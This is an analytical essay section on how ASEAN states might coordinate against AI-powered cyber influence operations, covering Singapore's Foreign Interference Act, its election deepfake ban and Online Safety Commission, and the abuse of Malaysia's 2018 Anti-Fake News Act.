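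### Coordination between Asian states

States can coordinate by sharing information about operations, agreeing on definitions or setting common rules. Haciyakupoglu and her co-authors mentioned regional forums in 2018, but two of her colleagues made the detailed proposal on AI, which is for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Benjamin Ang, who heads CENS, and Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman published it in September 2024 as an RSIS commentary, *Enhancing ASEAN Cooperation Against AI-Powered Cyber Influence Operations*.

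Ang and Muhammad Faizal argue that states need to tell each other what they find, because an operator can create persuasive content in one country and send it anywhere. States with less money and experience would also benefit from training by more digitally advanced ones. The two authors want defence ministries to make fuller use of the ASEAN defence ministers' Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE) and do not ask for a new body. ACICE already runs a platform for sharing information about malware and helps to organise a Digital Defence Symposium, where defence officials could study AI-powered operations with civilian agencies and technology companies.

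A platform for sharing malware warnings is a sensible place to start, but it only partly suits influence operations. A malicious file is a threat on any computer, so a technical warning from Manila is useful in Hanoi. Countries could share website addresses and lists of fake accounts in the same way. But one government may see a political post as manipulation while another sees it as ordinary criticism.

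Secrecy is the larger obstacle. Ang and Muhammad Faizal acknowledge that defence establishments guard threat information closely. Pandie said at DRUMS 2024 that Southeast Asian governments often hesitate to disclose interference because they fear repercussions and harm to internal security. Indonesian officials flagged disinformation cases without revealing whether the sources were domestic or foreign. A closed channel would partly solve this problem, because a ministry could warn its neighbours without publicly accusing anyone. But the ministry would have to trust every other member of the channel with the warning, including any that are friendly with the suspected state.

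The suspected source of an influence campaign will sometimes be another ASEAN member, as in the dispute between Thailand and Cambodia and Singapore's complaint about PAS politicians. Jacobo Quintanilla of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, pointed out in 2025 that no ASEAN norm explicitly prohibits cross-border disinformation campaigns. Quintanilla suggested developing such norms, along with voluntary codes of conduct for politicians and discreet channels for checking rumours during a crisis. The centre has helped political parties in Thailand and Indonesia agree on codes for social media.

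A rumour channel looks the most practical of these ideas. Surachanee Sriyai found that during the border dispute, Thai official announcements lagged behind viral stories, and non-state actors filled the gap with false ones. If officials from the two governments could telephone each other about a faked image, they might stop it from inflaming the conflict. The channel would be much less useful if one of the governments had spread the false story itself.

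Participants at DRUMS 2024 also discussed an ASEAN centre against fake news, jointly developed software for detecting AI content, and common definitions, on which ASEAN had made some progress under Indonesia's chairmanship in 2023. They cautioned that ASEAN members face different risks because their trade ties and foreign policies differ. In 2025 others suggested starting with harms that everyone condemns, and cited cooperation among six Southeast Asian countries against child sexual abuse material. Extending such cooperation to political propaganda would be much harder, however, because some governments may want to protect their own propagandists.

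### Singapore's laws and Malaysia's example

Singapore has gone further than most of its neighbours in using law against foreign campaigns. Its Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 (FICA) lets the home affairs minister order platforms to block accounts or content linked to a foreign campaign. The Ministry of Home Affairs' web page explaining the bill, *Foreign Interference*, lists the 2020 *Countermeasures* report as further reading, so officials knew of the work by Haciyakupoglu and her colleagues, though this does not prove that it shaped the law.

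In July 2024 the ministry used FICA to order social media companies to stop users in Singapore from seeing 95 accounts. The accounts had spread videos about the country's change of prime minister, and the ministry linked them to the network of Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman. RSIS's summary of Chew's talk dates the use of these powers to 2023. In October 2024 the government used the Broadcasting Act, rather than FICA, to block ten websites that it said foreign actors had set up to look Singaporean and could use for hostile campaigns.

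Such orders can interrupt a campaign quickly, even when the operator is beyond the reach of a Singapore court. But blocking a website does little to hinder its owner if an AI model can fill a replacement within days, as CopyCop's 200 new sites in one year suggest. An order is likely to do more damage to accounts that took years to gain followers.

The 2024 election law bans deepfakes and other digitally manipulated content that misrepresents candidates, whoever made it, which avoids the difficulty of proving foreign involvement. The Manila Times (2024) reported that the proposed ban would run from the issue of the writ of election until polls close. Iau explained in *Singapore seeks to fight deepfakes in elections with new laws* that candidates would be able to flag fakes of themselves. The law's narrow scope limits the danger to free speech but leaves large gaps. The AI videos that attacked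 Lawrence Wong in early 2026 appeared outside an election period, and a cloned voice of an election official giving the wrong polling hours would not misrepresent a candidate.

An Online Safety Commission, set up under a 2025 act, was due to open on 29 June 2026 and give victims of other deepfakes a separate, quick route to relief, according to Singapore Law Watch's *When a deepfake image becomes real harm*. This comes close to the accessible redress that Haciyakupoglu and Rao wanted for survivors. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) notes that broad controls could deter innovation and that digital rights advocates may worry that identity checks or monitoring would weaken privacy.

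Haciyakupoglu's own paper *The 'Fake News' Label and Politicisation of Malaysia's Elections* (2018) contains a strong warning about laws of this kind. It examines how politicians used the term "fake news" before the May 2018 election. A deputy minister declared that any information about 1MDB, a state investment fund at the centre of a corruption scandal, would count as fake news unless the government had verified it. Investigations after the election indicated that some of the accusations about 1MDB might have been accurate.

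About a month before the vote, Malaysia's ruling coalition introduced an Anti-Fake News Act that covered any news "wholly or partly false". The authorities used it to investigate the opposition leader Mahathir Mohamad, who had said that his plane was sabotaged, and another opposition politician, Rafizi Ramli. Haciyakupoglu found that the law achieved little. The only person she reported as sentenced was a Danish citizen, the investigations of the two politicians reached no conclusion, false messages kept going viral and the law attracted new criticism. The coalition lost the election, but she did not try to measure how much disinformation or the law affected the result. *Beyond Legal Measures*, a study of Malaysia's responses to misinformation, dates the act's repeal to 2020.

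Haciyakupoglu's criticism extended beyond the government. False stories about Bangladeshi "phantom voters" may have helped the opposition, and leading politicians accused their rivals of inviting foreign influence, mostly to discredit them. She called for politicians, parties and the media to reform their conduct. A law against falsehood cannot bring about that reform, and in Malaysia it gave one side another way to attack its opponents.

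Singapore's two laws are better drafted than Malaysia's in that neither lets a minister punish a story merely because part of it is wrong. FICA requires a foreign connection, and the election law requires a manipulated depiction of a candidate. But FICA leaves the first decision to a minister, and appeals against blocking orders go to a special tribunal rather than the ordinary courts. There is also a local precedent for concern about abuse, since ministers used a separate law on online falsehoods during the 2020 election to issue several notices to opposition politicians and parties. The 95 accounts are a weak example of such abuse because the ministry tied them to a foreign network, not a domestic party, but the next case may be less clear.

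Singapore has refused to publish how often it detects foreign operations and how often it acts on them, so nobody outside government can tell whether the 2024 orders covered most of what officials had found or a small and selective part of it. It has a reasonable argument for secrecy, because detailed numbers could help operators work out what investigators can see. Graham Brookie told DRUMS that authorities should describe threats openly, without exaggerating or playing them down. An annual total, published after a delay and without naming methods or suspects, would partly follow that advice and reveal little to an operator. It would also help Singapore ask its neighbours for more openness, since its own silence is an example of the reluctance that Pandie described.
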